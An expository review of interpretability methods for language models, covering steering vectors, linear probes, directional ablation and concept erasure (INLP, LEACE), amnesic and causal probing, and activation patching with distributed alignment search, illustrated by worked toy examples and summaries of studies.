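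To find out why separation predicts steerability, they generated artificial activations from many overlapping features and designated one feature as the target. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the target's true direction. This supports the idea that steering fails when the estimated vector is wrong. The simulation doesn't test whether the same holds in a language model, where nobody knows the true direction. The study also used only multiple-choice questions and did not check whether steering reduced fluency.

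*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes another explanation, in which each difference between activations combines several concepts whose directions may overlap, and the resulting geometry varies from sample to sample. This would make the effect on an individual prompt hard to predict. Both accounts can be right, because the statistics from Braun and from Bhattarai and Alhanai predict averages over a dataset.

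Failing to steer a model toward a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks a direction for it. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) found hundreds of concepts that seemed impossible to steer but became steerable after slight changes to the tokens and layers used to extract the steering vector.

An average effect in the intended direction can also be misleading. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector from the average difference between correct and wrong answers and added it to Gemma-3-4B while the model scored answers to questions about social bias and safety. The vector raised the log-probability of the answer the model already preferred more than that of the other answer, even when the preferred answer was wrong. A vector that represented correctness should favour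 the correct answer whichever one the model preferred, and Yu and colleagues conclude that theirs represents how probable the model finds an answer. On a dataset where the model is usually right, the two interpretations predict nearly the same average effect, so researchers have to report results separately for the questions it gets wrong.

### Probing and steering at the same side effect

AxBench compared the probe and the difference of means as two fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker also tested the directions between them. Their formula is

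w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × difference of means

where Σ is the covariance within each class and I is the identity matrix. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where the difference of means is (1, 0) and the correlation is 0.8, λ = 0 gives the best classifier, (1, −0.8). Setting λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4), and λ = 10 gives (1, −0.07), which is almost the difference of means.

They measured probing and steering along this path in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used TruthfulQA questions for the concept of truthfulness and reviews of restaurants and other businesses for sentiment. Every direction again had the same side effect on neutral sentences.

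Probing worked best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The AUC was 0.60 to 0.89 at the difference of means. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives directions much nearer the difference of means. In a sweep over ten layers, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probing direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

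For truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well, and a direction between them worked 27–56% better. The advantage of this intermediate direction shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text to estimate the directions and to steer, so it probably came from using different kinds of text for the two steps.

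These results fit the distinction Yao and colleagues drew between probes and added vectors. A model may use a feature even if the probe that detects it steers badly, or if the feature's difference of means is a mediocre detector.

### Causal probes

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, worked out what determines the effect of a small push in a particular context. They picked out words that express a concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and derived an approximation for the change in those words' total probability P:

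change in P ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity measures how much adding v changes the scores of different tokens relative to each other. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), which depends only on the context. Alignment is the correlation between a token's score change and whether it is one of the concept's words, so it is negative if v mostly raises the scores of other words. All three weight tokens by their current probabilities. Responsiveness is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and 0.01 when P is 0.0001, so with the same capacity and alignment, adding v changes P fifty times less in the second case.

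Across 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could make the vector suppress its own concept. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Random directions showed the same pattern. Steering therefore mostly shifts probability among continuations that the context already allows. If the concept would be out of place in the prompts, an experiment may fail with any vector.

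Capacity was concentrated in a small part of the space. The model's output was sensitive to roughly 23 to 47 directions at a time, about 1% of the dimensions, and which directions mattered depended on the context. The difference of means had 26% more capacity than the weights of a linear probe, which helps explain why adding probe weights steers the model badly.

Shafran and Geva used this finding to build causal probes. For each concept, they averaged the sensitivity of the output over many activations and kept the 128 directions with the largest average effect. They then trained a linear probe, projecting its weights back onto the subspace spanned by these directions after every training step. Compared with unrestricted probes, these probes improved steering by a median of 17% for Llama, 23% for Mistral, 57% for Qwen and 118% for Gemma. Median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only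 from 93.8% to 90.4%.

This shows that the concept can be read from directions that strongly affect the output, and that much of an ordinary probe lies outside those directions. But the restriction selects directions for their effect on the output, so it partly guarantees better steering. In the toy network, it would favour the second coordinate, which has a large effect but carries no information. Training the probe to detect the concept guards against this only if nothing in the data correlates with the concept by accident. Causal probes often steered about as well as the difference of means, which doesn't require measuring sensitivity.

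### Labels and effects at different strengths

Researchers usually confirm an SAE feature's label by steering with the feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show what this test can miss by using a grid in which they vary the strength and compare one feature, several features together and random directions.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model wrote that it had no personal thoughts or emotions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added its direction at different strengths while asking the model questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient. A typical activation at the feature's layer has a length of about 1,577.

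| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged by a standard check for degenerate text | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Strengthening the feature replaced the disclaimers with contemplative text about "the nature of thought". If the feature produced disclaimers, strengthening it should have kept their rate high. The label therefore described when the feature was active, but not the effect of increasing it.

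The standard check missed a weakness in this example. At a strength of +500, only 12 of 96 answers had varied vocabulary and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result, with steered answers almost as varied as unsteered ones. Its label combined self-disclaimers with comparisons to humans. Subtracting its direction at a strength of 200 lowered the rate of disclaimers from 97% to 61%, as one would expect from the label. It also unexpectedly raised the share of answers in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no further coherent switch, so it is unclear how often this happens.

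They also found an effect that did not appear when they tested features one at a time. Subtracting any one of three features from Qwen's activations at a strength of 500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. Subtracting all three at once produced text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of ingredients. A strict check found such codes in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount produced them in 6 of 2,400 answers, and five other sets of three features produced none in 360. The damage therefore depended on which directions they subtracted, not just on how much the activations changed.

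### Comparing steering vectors with SAE features

If a steering vector and an SAE column both represent a concept, breaking the vector down into SAE columns should recover the one for that concept. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B with 950 concepts from AxBench and a computer-security benchmark, using four steering methods at five layers. The matching column was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of the concepts. Picking 20 columns at random from a dictionary of 16,384 would include the matching one 0.12% of the time. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

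One reading is that the steering vectors do not represent the concepts, and two of Shukla's observations support it. Vectors computed directly from activations overlapped with some SAE columns, but those columns mostly responded to formatting and syntax, as expected if the texts with and without the concept also differed in style. Vectors trained by gradient descent to change the output had the largest effects and were nearly orthogonal to the columns for their concepts. The toy network behaves the same way, since training a vector to change the output would find the second coordinate.

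The other reading, that the SAE columns are not the model's features, also has independent evidence. Paulo and Belrose found that retrained SAEs often learn different features, so a column missing from one dictionary may be present in another. The AxBench detection scores also suggest that the column labeled with the concept was often the wrong one to look for, so even a vector that represented the concept perfectly could fail to match it.

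The decomposition method can also cause a failure. An SAE's encoder is trained on whole activations, but a difference of means is much shorter and lacks the component that activations typically share. If a concept weakens a feature, that feature's coefficient is negative, and the encoder sets it to zero.

The result therefore rules out the assumption that steering vectors and labelled SAE columns are two estimates of the same direction, but it doesn't show which is wrong. Running the same decomposition on vectors built from known dictionary columns would show how often the method recovers those columns. Gradient-trained vectors support Shukla's conclusion more strongly, because training selects them only for their effect on the output.

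### Effects outside the model's usual computation

Even a vector that passes every behavioural test may be one of many with the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* using a linear approximation. Adding a small multiple αv of a vector v to an activation changes the output scores by approximately αJv, where J is the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding α(v + v₀) has approximately the same effect as adding αv. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, adding (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 5).

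Their experiments support a weaker conclusion than this. They steered two models on five traits, such as formality and politeness, and found that steering with v plus a random orthogonal vector gave about the same classifier score for the trait as steering with v alone. But in Qwen, an orthogonal vector of the same length as v changed the next-token scores 85–105% as much as v did, so the outputs were far from identical. In one case, two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54) gave similar sentiment scores, perhaps because neither had much effect on sentiment. J also varies with the context, so a vector that has no effect in one context may have one in another. Braun's thesis provides more practical evidence, since seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well.

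Steering may also produce an activation that the model never produces by itself. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under standard assumptions about a model's weights, a steered activation almost surely differs from the activation that any prompt would produce. A model has only countably many possible prompts, so their activations form a countable set of points in a continuous space, and a shift by v has zero probability of landing exactly on another of these points.

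The theorem concerns only exact matches, so a steered activation could still lie extremely close to a natural one. Mishra and colleagues therefore also searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three models, both by inverting the activations into text and by filling the prompt with examples of the desired behaviour. The closest activations they found were still clearly different from the steered ones. A better prompt could exist, but the result supports their warning that steering a model into harmful behaviour does not show that a user could cause the same behaviour with a prompt.

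How far steering pushes activations outside their normal range depends on the direction as well as the strength. In the two-coordinate example, a step of length 1 along the difference of means spans 1.7 within-class standard deviations. A step of the same length along the best classifier spans 2.2, because it moves the two coordinates in opposite directions, and they rarely vary that way. Later layers have had little training on activations outside the normal range, so they may not respond to them as they do to ordinary ones.

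Steering can also trigger a computation without supplying the feature that normally starts it. Function vectors, which researchers extract from the outputs of attention heads, can make a model perform a task such as giving the opposite of a word. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found function vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy, although projecting them onto the vocabulary gave incoherent lists of words. Five of them were unreadable with every decoder tested. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors from open-ended questions were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions about the same concept. These vectors clearly cause the behaviour, but they differ too much between formats to represent the concept in general.

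An intervention can also succeed when the subspace doesn't represent the concept it is named after. In *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, intervening on a subspace for "arithmetic truth" could change a model's incorrect judgements to correct ones. But probes on new examples could recover only the model's own prediction from that subspace, not whether the sum was right. Steering alone would not have shown this, because flipping a wrong "true" or "false" prediction corrects it without any representation of the truth.

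## Evidence from removing a direction

If a model relies on a direction, deleting that direction should damage the behaviour that depends on it. Researchers test this with directional ablation. At a chosen layer, they replace each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · w)w

where w is the unit vector for the candidate direction, and run the rest of the network on the result. Every ablated activation has a projection of zero onto w. Suppose w is a candidate direction for French in a model that answers French questions in French. The usual inference is that the model needed the feature if it stops answering in French after the ablation, and did not need it if nothing changes.

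Ablation avoids one weakness of steering. In the toy network whose score for French was a + 10b, adding to b had the largest effect even though b was always zero on real inputs. Ablating b on those inputs changes nothing, while ablating a erases the difference in score between French and other text. But the usual inference from ablation also assumes that it removes the feature from the activations, which is often false.

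### Refitting the probe

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) checked this assumption by training a new probe on the ablated activations. The main experiments used small networks trained on formal tasks. In the parity task, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the bracket task, it outputs how many brackets are open. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. In a transformer trained on brackets, ablating the probe's direction reduced the model's task accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe on the ablated activations still scored 100%.

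Suppose, for example, that the activation stores a yes-or-no label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Ablating the probe's direction gives (0, y), and a new probe can still read the label perfectly from the second coordinate. If the later layers use only the first coordinate, the model's accuracy collapses even though the label is still available. Accuracy stays the same if they use only the second, even though the model depends entirely on the label.

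A large drop supports the claim that the later layers, with their current weights, depend on something along w. It does not show that the feature is necessary for the task. A drop of zero shows even less, because the model may use another copy of the feature.

The probe's direction can also be a poor target for a purely numerical reason. Researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same variance before fitting a probe. Converting the weights back to the original coordinates divides each one by that coordinate's standard deviation, so coordinates that hardly vary can dominate the result. In a version of Mamba-130M fine-tuned on parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random direction, and ablating it lowered accuracy by 0.02%. (Mamba is a language model that carries a running state forward instead of using attention.)

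The layer where a probe works best may also differ from the layer where ablation does the most damage. In Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer that Jiang fine-tuned on brackets, the probe was most accurate at the last layer. Ablation did the most damage four layers earlier, where it lowered performance by 30 percentage points.

### Iterative nullspace projection

One remedy is to keep ablating until no linear classifier can find the feature. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced this method as iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

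1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the activations.
2. Project the classifier's direction out of every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations.
4. Repeat until the new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

Step 2 projects the activations into the classifier's nullspace, which is the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. Each new direction is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so 35 rounds on a yes-or-no feature remove 35 dimensions. In the (y, y) example, the first round removes one coordinate and the second removes the other.

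INLP hides a feature only from linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to GloVe vectors for words with male or female associations. A linear classifier separated the two groups with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0% after INLP. Transformers also have nonlinear layers, so a model could in principle still use a feature that no linear probe can detect after INLP.

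Jiang deleted INLP subspaces inside running models and compared the damage with that from deleting random subspaces of the same dimension. This control is necessary because removing many directions harms a model whatever they represent. The accuracy drops below are scaled so that 0 means no loss and 1 means a fall to chance.

| Task and model | Width | Directions removed (average) | Drop, INLP subspace | Drop, random subspace |
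|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | 128 | 96 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Brackets, small transformer | 128 | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Brackets, small transformer | 128 | 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 768 | 140 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 768 | 255 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

On parity, ablating a single direction had lowered the small networks' performance by less than 5%, so the near-zero drops were misleading. The two bracket rows show why the number of directions removed matters. Removing 100 of 128 dimensions does so much damage by itself that the comparison provides little evidence about brackets, but the difference is clear when 32 are removed.

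The results for the two pretrained models need some caution. Erasure was often incomplete, with only 4 of 16 runs across both tasks bringing the probe down to chance before reaching the limit of 256 directions. The drop also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. In the parity task, the feature is the answer itself, and Jiang erased it within the last three layers of Pythia and the last two of Mamba, where a model that answers correctly must already hold the answer in some form. A large drop there is close to what we should expect, and it is weak evidence about features that only partly determine a model's output.

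One run of a small Mamba model gave the opposite result. Removing 23 directions at its last layer reduced a newly trained linear probe to 51.4% accuracy on parity, but the model's own performance did not drop. The model's output depended only on the edited activations, so they must still have contained the answer in a form that the probe missed.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed combining INLP with a test of behaviour in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed grammatical properties from the final layer of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time.

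| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The evidence that the model uses part of speech is good, since removing the same number of random directions did far less damage than removing the part-of-speech directions. The evidence is poor for grammatical relations, because iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removed nearly the whole space and removing as many random directions did almost as much damage. The start of a phrase was easy to read from the activations, but removing that information did no harm.

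A second control tested whether the damage came from losing the property itself or from losing other information removed with it. Elazar and colleagues gave the output layer the property's correct value as an extra input and retrained that layer. Word accuracy rose to 97.3% for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP had also removed other useful information when it removed grammatical relations. A score can exceed the original 94% because the extra input and retraining add three to four points even when nothing is removed from BERT.

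Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy does not indicate how important a property is to the model. They found almost no correlation between the two, but this is weak evidence because they tested only six properties. The individual cases are more persuasive, but they depend on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the experiment above. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

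### Erasure in a single step

For a yes-or-no feature, removing one direction can work about as well as removing dozens. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) projected out only the difference between the two classes' mean word vectors. Linear classifiers then predicted gender about as poorly as they did after 35 rounds of INLP, and the similarities between other words changed less.

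*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. This holds for every convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss used to train probes. To show that equal means are sufficient, the proof replaces each activation with the mean of its class. For a linear predictor and a convex loss, this replacement cannot increase the average loss. If the class means are equal, all the replaced activations are identical, so a predictor gives the same output for all of them. Conversely, if the means differ, moving the weights slightly from zero along the difference between the means improves on a constant guess.

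The theorem also explains what went wrong in Jiang's experiments. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the difference of means is (1, 0) and the best classifier is (1, −0.8), with an accuracy of 80%. Ablating the classifier's direction leaves a gap between the class means, and a new classifier reaches 59%. Ablating (1, 0) leaves only the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both classes, so a new classifier does no better than chance. So for a yes-or-no feature, the refit check fails because the researcher ablated the probe's weights. Ablating the difference of means would pass the check, at least on the data used to compute the means.

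Many edits equalise the class means, and LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least on average. For a yes-or-no feature, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · v)] v

where v is the difference of means, μ is the mean of all activations, and w = Σ⁻¹v is the direction of the best linear classifier, with Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit measures the feature with the probe and subtracts along the difference of means, so it uses each vector for the purpose that suits it. In the two-coordinate example, with μ = 0, it turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.8x₂, x₂), replacing the first coordinate with its best estimate from the second. The average squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for ablating (1, 0).

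*MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary ablation of the difference of means is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have zero mean and equal, uncorrelated variance in every direction. Real activations do not meet these conditions. For example, if all projections onto w lie between 10 and 12, ordinary ablation sets them to zero, a value that later layers never normally receive, while LEACE leaves the average activation unchanged.

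Erasing one direction is always enough to hide a yes-or-no feature from linear probes, so successful erasure does not show how many dimensions the model uses for that feature. Cho and colleagues make this point about their own results. Erasing the correctness direction lowered detection of correct answers to chance in all five models they tested, but this would happen whether the mechanism had one dimension or eight. They also measured the effect on the probe, so the result shows that the probe depended on the direction but not whether the model did.

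After a feature is erased at one layer, later layers may also recompute it from other information in the text. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the feature at every layer in turn, and uses it to measure how much language models rely on part of speech.

### Features that correlate with the task

Erasure is hardest to interpret when the feature correlates with the task. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in image models, including chest X-ray models. The X-ray task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the feature to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat the condition.

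Suppose an activation has one coordinate for the lung (1 if collapsed, −1 if not) and one for the tube (1 if present, −1 if not), and the two agree in 80% of patients. LEACE then subtracts 0.6 times the tube coordinate from the lung coordinate and sets the tube coordinate to zero:

| Patient | Share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 10% | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) |
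| No collapse, tube | 10% | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) |
| No collapse, no tube | 40% | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) |

Patients with and without a tube now have the same average, so the erasure has succeeded by LEACE's standard. But among patients with a collapsed lung, the first coordinate still shows exactly who has a tube. The edit has also weakened the evidence about the lung, since 80% of patients are now much closer to the boundary at zero. He et al. prove that when two yes-or-no labels correlate, no edit can hide the feature from linear probes both overall and within each task class unless it also removes all linear evidence about the task. On real X-rays, the tube remained detectable within each diagnosis after LEACE.

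A drop in performance after erasing a direction may therefore reflect damage to other computations. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. Erasing the direction associated with these failures lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing a random direction raised it by an average of 0.3 points across ten trials. Liu concludes that the direction overlaps with computation the model needs to answer questions. This is plausible, but these failures are defined partly by a wrong answer, so the direction was bound to correlate with the task. The experiment therefore cannot establish whether the model uses a representation of this kind of failure.

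### Self-repair

Later parts of a model can also hide the effect of an ablation by compensating for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer in models recalling facts made another attention layer contribute more to the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found compensation in several model families on ordinary training text after disabling individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes more than made up for the missing head.

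Part of this compensation arises because a transformer normalises the residual stream, roughly by dividing it by its length, before converting it into scores. Suppose one head adds a vector of length 6 to a stream whose other contents are orthogonal to it and have length 8, so the total length is 10. Before normalisation, the head contributes 2 to the correct answer's score and everything else contributes 4, so the normalised score is 6/10 = 0.6. Without the head, it is 4/8 = 0.5. The head supplied 0.2 of the original 0.6, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.1. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less when the head is missing.

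These studies removed network components, and *The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether models compensate for missing features in the same way. The effect of normalisation, however, also applies to directional ablation, because projecting out a direction shortens the residual stream vector. A small drop after directional ablation can therefore understate how much the direction contributes in the intact model.

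### Effects on the probe without effects on the output

An ablation can greatly change a probe's reading without changing the model's output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in Gemma-2-2B using transcoders. These are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they reconstruct the output of feedforward blocks from a few active units. For each prompt, they traced which units contributed to a concept probe's score and which contributed to the next token's score. They then removed the units that appeared in only one of the two sets.

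Removing the probe-only units lowered the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and the sentiment score from 28.3 to −12.1 without changing the model's most probable next token on any prompt. A reasoning probe showed the same pattern with a smaller change in score. For truthfulness, removing them changed the next token on 25% of prompts. Removing the output-only units changed the next token on 92–100% of prompts but moved the probe scores by at most 0.7.

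Palit and colleagues interpret this as evidence that representing a concept and producing output are separate processes. The experiment does show that a probe's score can fall by more than half with no visible effect on the next token. But they chose the probe-only units for their small influence on that token, which partly explains the lack of change. The measure also misses probability shifts that leave the top token in place, and any effect on later tokens. Removing the units that belonged to both sets lowered the truthfulness score from 41.9 to 2.9 and changed the next token on 67% of prompts, so at least part of what the truthfulness probe detects also affects the output.

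Even when removing a direction lowers a probe's accuracy, the effect may disappear on new data. Liu trained a classifier to distinguish three kinds of failure on medical questions from Llama's activations. Removing three directions out of 4,096 lowered its accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8%, while removing random directions had no effect. But when Liu computed the directions on one half of the data and tested the classifier on the other, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The directions had fitted chance patterns in the examples used to compute them. The 25.8% score was already suspicious because a classifier with no information about three equally common classes should get about 33% right. Researchers therefore need to test ablations on held-out data, just as they do probes.

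### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed two measures for checking an intervention before drawing conclusions from the model's behaviour. Completeness is how thoroughly the intervention changes the target feature, and selectivity is how little it changes other features. Both use validation probes trained on separate data and applied to the activations before and after the intervention.

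They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys opens the door", with the verb hidden. The target feature was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the feature to preserve was the number of the other noun ("keys"). After a perfect removal, the validation probe should give singular and plural a probability of 50% each. For a feature with two values,

completeness = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

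where p is the probability that the probe gives to "plural" after the edit. If p is still 0.9, completeness is 0.2. Selectivity is one minus the change in the other feature's probabilities, divided by the largest change possible. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.7, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78.

In BERT's last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. AlterRep, a related method that uses the same classifiers but moves each activation to the opposite side of their boundaries, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Methods that edit activations by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe also achieved high completeness, but their selectivity was 0.40 or lower. But these gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was best in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same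 measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M.

These measures complement the refit check. If a representation stores y twice, as (y, y), a validation probe that uses only the first coordinate would indicate complete removal after that coordinate is ablated, but a refitted probe would recover y from the second. The later layers of a trained model, however, do not adapt to the ablation. Canby and colleagues argue that the relevant question is whether the existing model uses a property, not whether a retrained one could.

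INLP's low completeness may be partly a measurement problem. The validation probes were trained only on ordinary activations, so they may give confident but arbitrary answers about activations from which the feature is missing. Canby and colleagues attribute this to the idea of removal itself, because an English subject is either singular or plural and no sentence corresponds to an activation with neither value. Changing the feature to its other value avoids the problem, since replacing "boy" with "boys" gives an ordinary sentence with its own activation.

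## Evidence from swapping feature values between inputs

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, gives a feature a value that came from another real input. The researcher therefore doesn't have to choose a steering strength, or produce an activation in which the feature has no value at all. The method uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher first runs the model on the source and saves the activation at one layer and token position. They then run the model on the base, replace one part of its activation at the same place with the corresponding part of the source's, and let the later layers finish the computation. If the part is a single direction v, the new activation is

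h′ = h_base + [(h_source − h_base) · v] v

The patched activation has the source's projection onto v and keeps the base's components orthogonal to v. Swapping a larger subspace replaces the projection onto each of its orthogonal basis directions in the same way.

Each pair of inputs gives a prediction that can fail. Suppose v is a candidate direction for whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the base is "The boy near the cars" and the source is "The girls near the house", the model should continue the base with "are" instead of "is" after the swap. If the source is "The girl near the houses", the model should still continue with "is", because both subjects are singular.

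### Testing a network against a program

The predictions come from a causal model, which is a small program whose variables the researcher can set. According to the theory of causal abstraction, this program is a faithful simplification of a network only if setting a variable in the program always has the same effect on the output as the corresponding swap in the network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a program that stores two inputs, p and q, and returns "p and q". Their network has two hidden units:

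h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, setting p to its source value makes the program return "true". In the network, replacing h₁ with its source value gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". The first hidden unit therefore does not play the role of p.

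Projecting the hidden activation onto the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives exactly x₁. Swapping along this direction raises the sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The program therefore describes the network, but a researcher who examines only single units will miss the match.

### Distributed alignment search

In a large network nobody knows the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it by gradient descent. It looks for a rotation R of the activation space after which the first k coordinates hold the program's variable. The swap is then

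h′ = R⁻¹(P₀ R h_base + P₁ R h_source)

where P₁ keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and P₀ does the reverse. A program with several variables gives each one its own block of coordinates. For many pairs of inputs, the researcher computes what the program would output after the swap, and adjusts R until the network's output matches. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Researchers measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, a perfect score for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in both. In practice, researchers can test only a sample of interventions.

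Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network that had learned to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Three different programs solve this task perfectly, so the network's ordinary answers cannot distinguish them. The table gives the accuracies for a network with 16 units per layer and eight dimensions per variable, where guessing scores about 0.50:

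| Variables in the program | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

An exhaustive search over groups of single units reached only 0.60 for the first program in layer 1. These scores come from the data used to learn the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high, but this cannot easily explain the difference between the first and third rows.

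A perfect score doesn't prove that the network has computed the variable in the program. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace of layer 9 that scored 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second". But when they searched inside this subspace, they could swap the identity of a single word with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The subspace apparently encoded the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. The same check on the equality network scored at chance, which suggests this network had computed the equality itself.

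In the original method, the researcher chooses the number of dimensions, k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns k along with the rotation. If swapping k dimensions is enough to change the output as predicted, the feature needs no more than k dimensions. Cho and colleagues used this to show that the correctness signal in their models occupies at most five causal dimensions, a limit that their erasure experiment could not provide.

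### How a swap can use a direction the model ignores

Gradient descent looks for any subspace that produces the right output, including one that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first carries the feature, but no later layer reads it. The second determines the output, but it is zero on every real input. Take (0, 0) as the base and (2, 0) as the source:

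| Part swapped | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1) | 1 |

The source's projection onto the diagonal is √2 and the base's is zero, so the swap adds √2 times (1, 1)/√2, which is (1, 1), to the base. The two inputs differ only in the first coordinate, but the swap also changes the second, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate "disconnected" and the second "dormant". They describe the result as an interpretability illusion because the diagonal seems to carry the feature to the output, although the network has no such route on real inputs.

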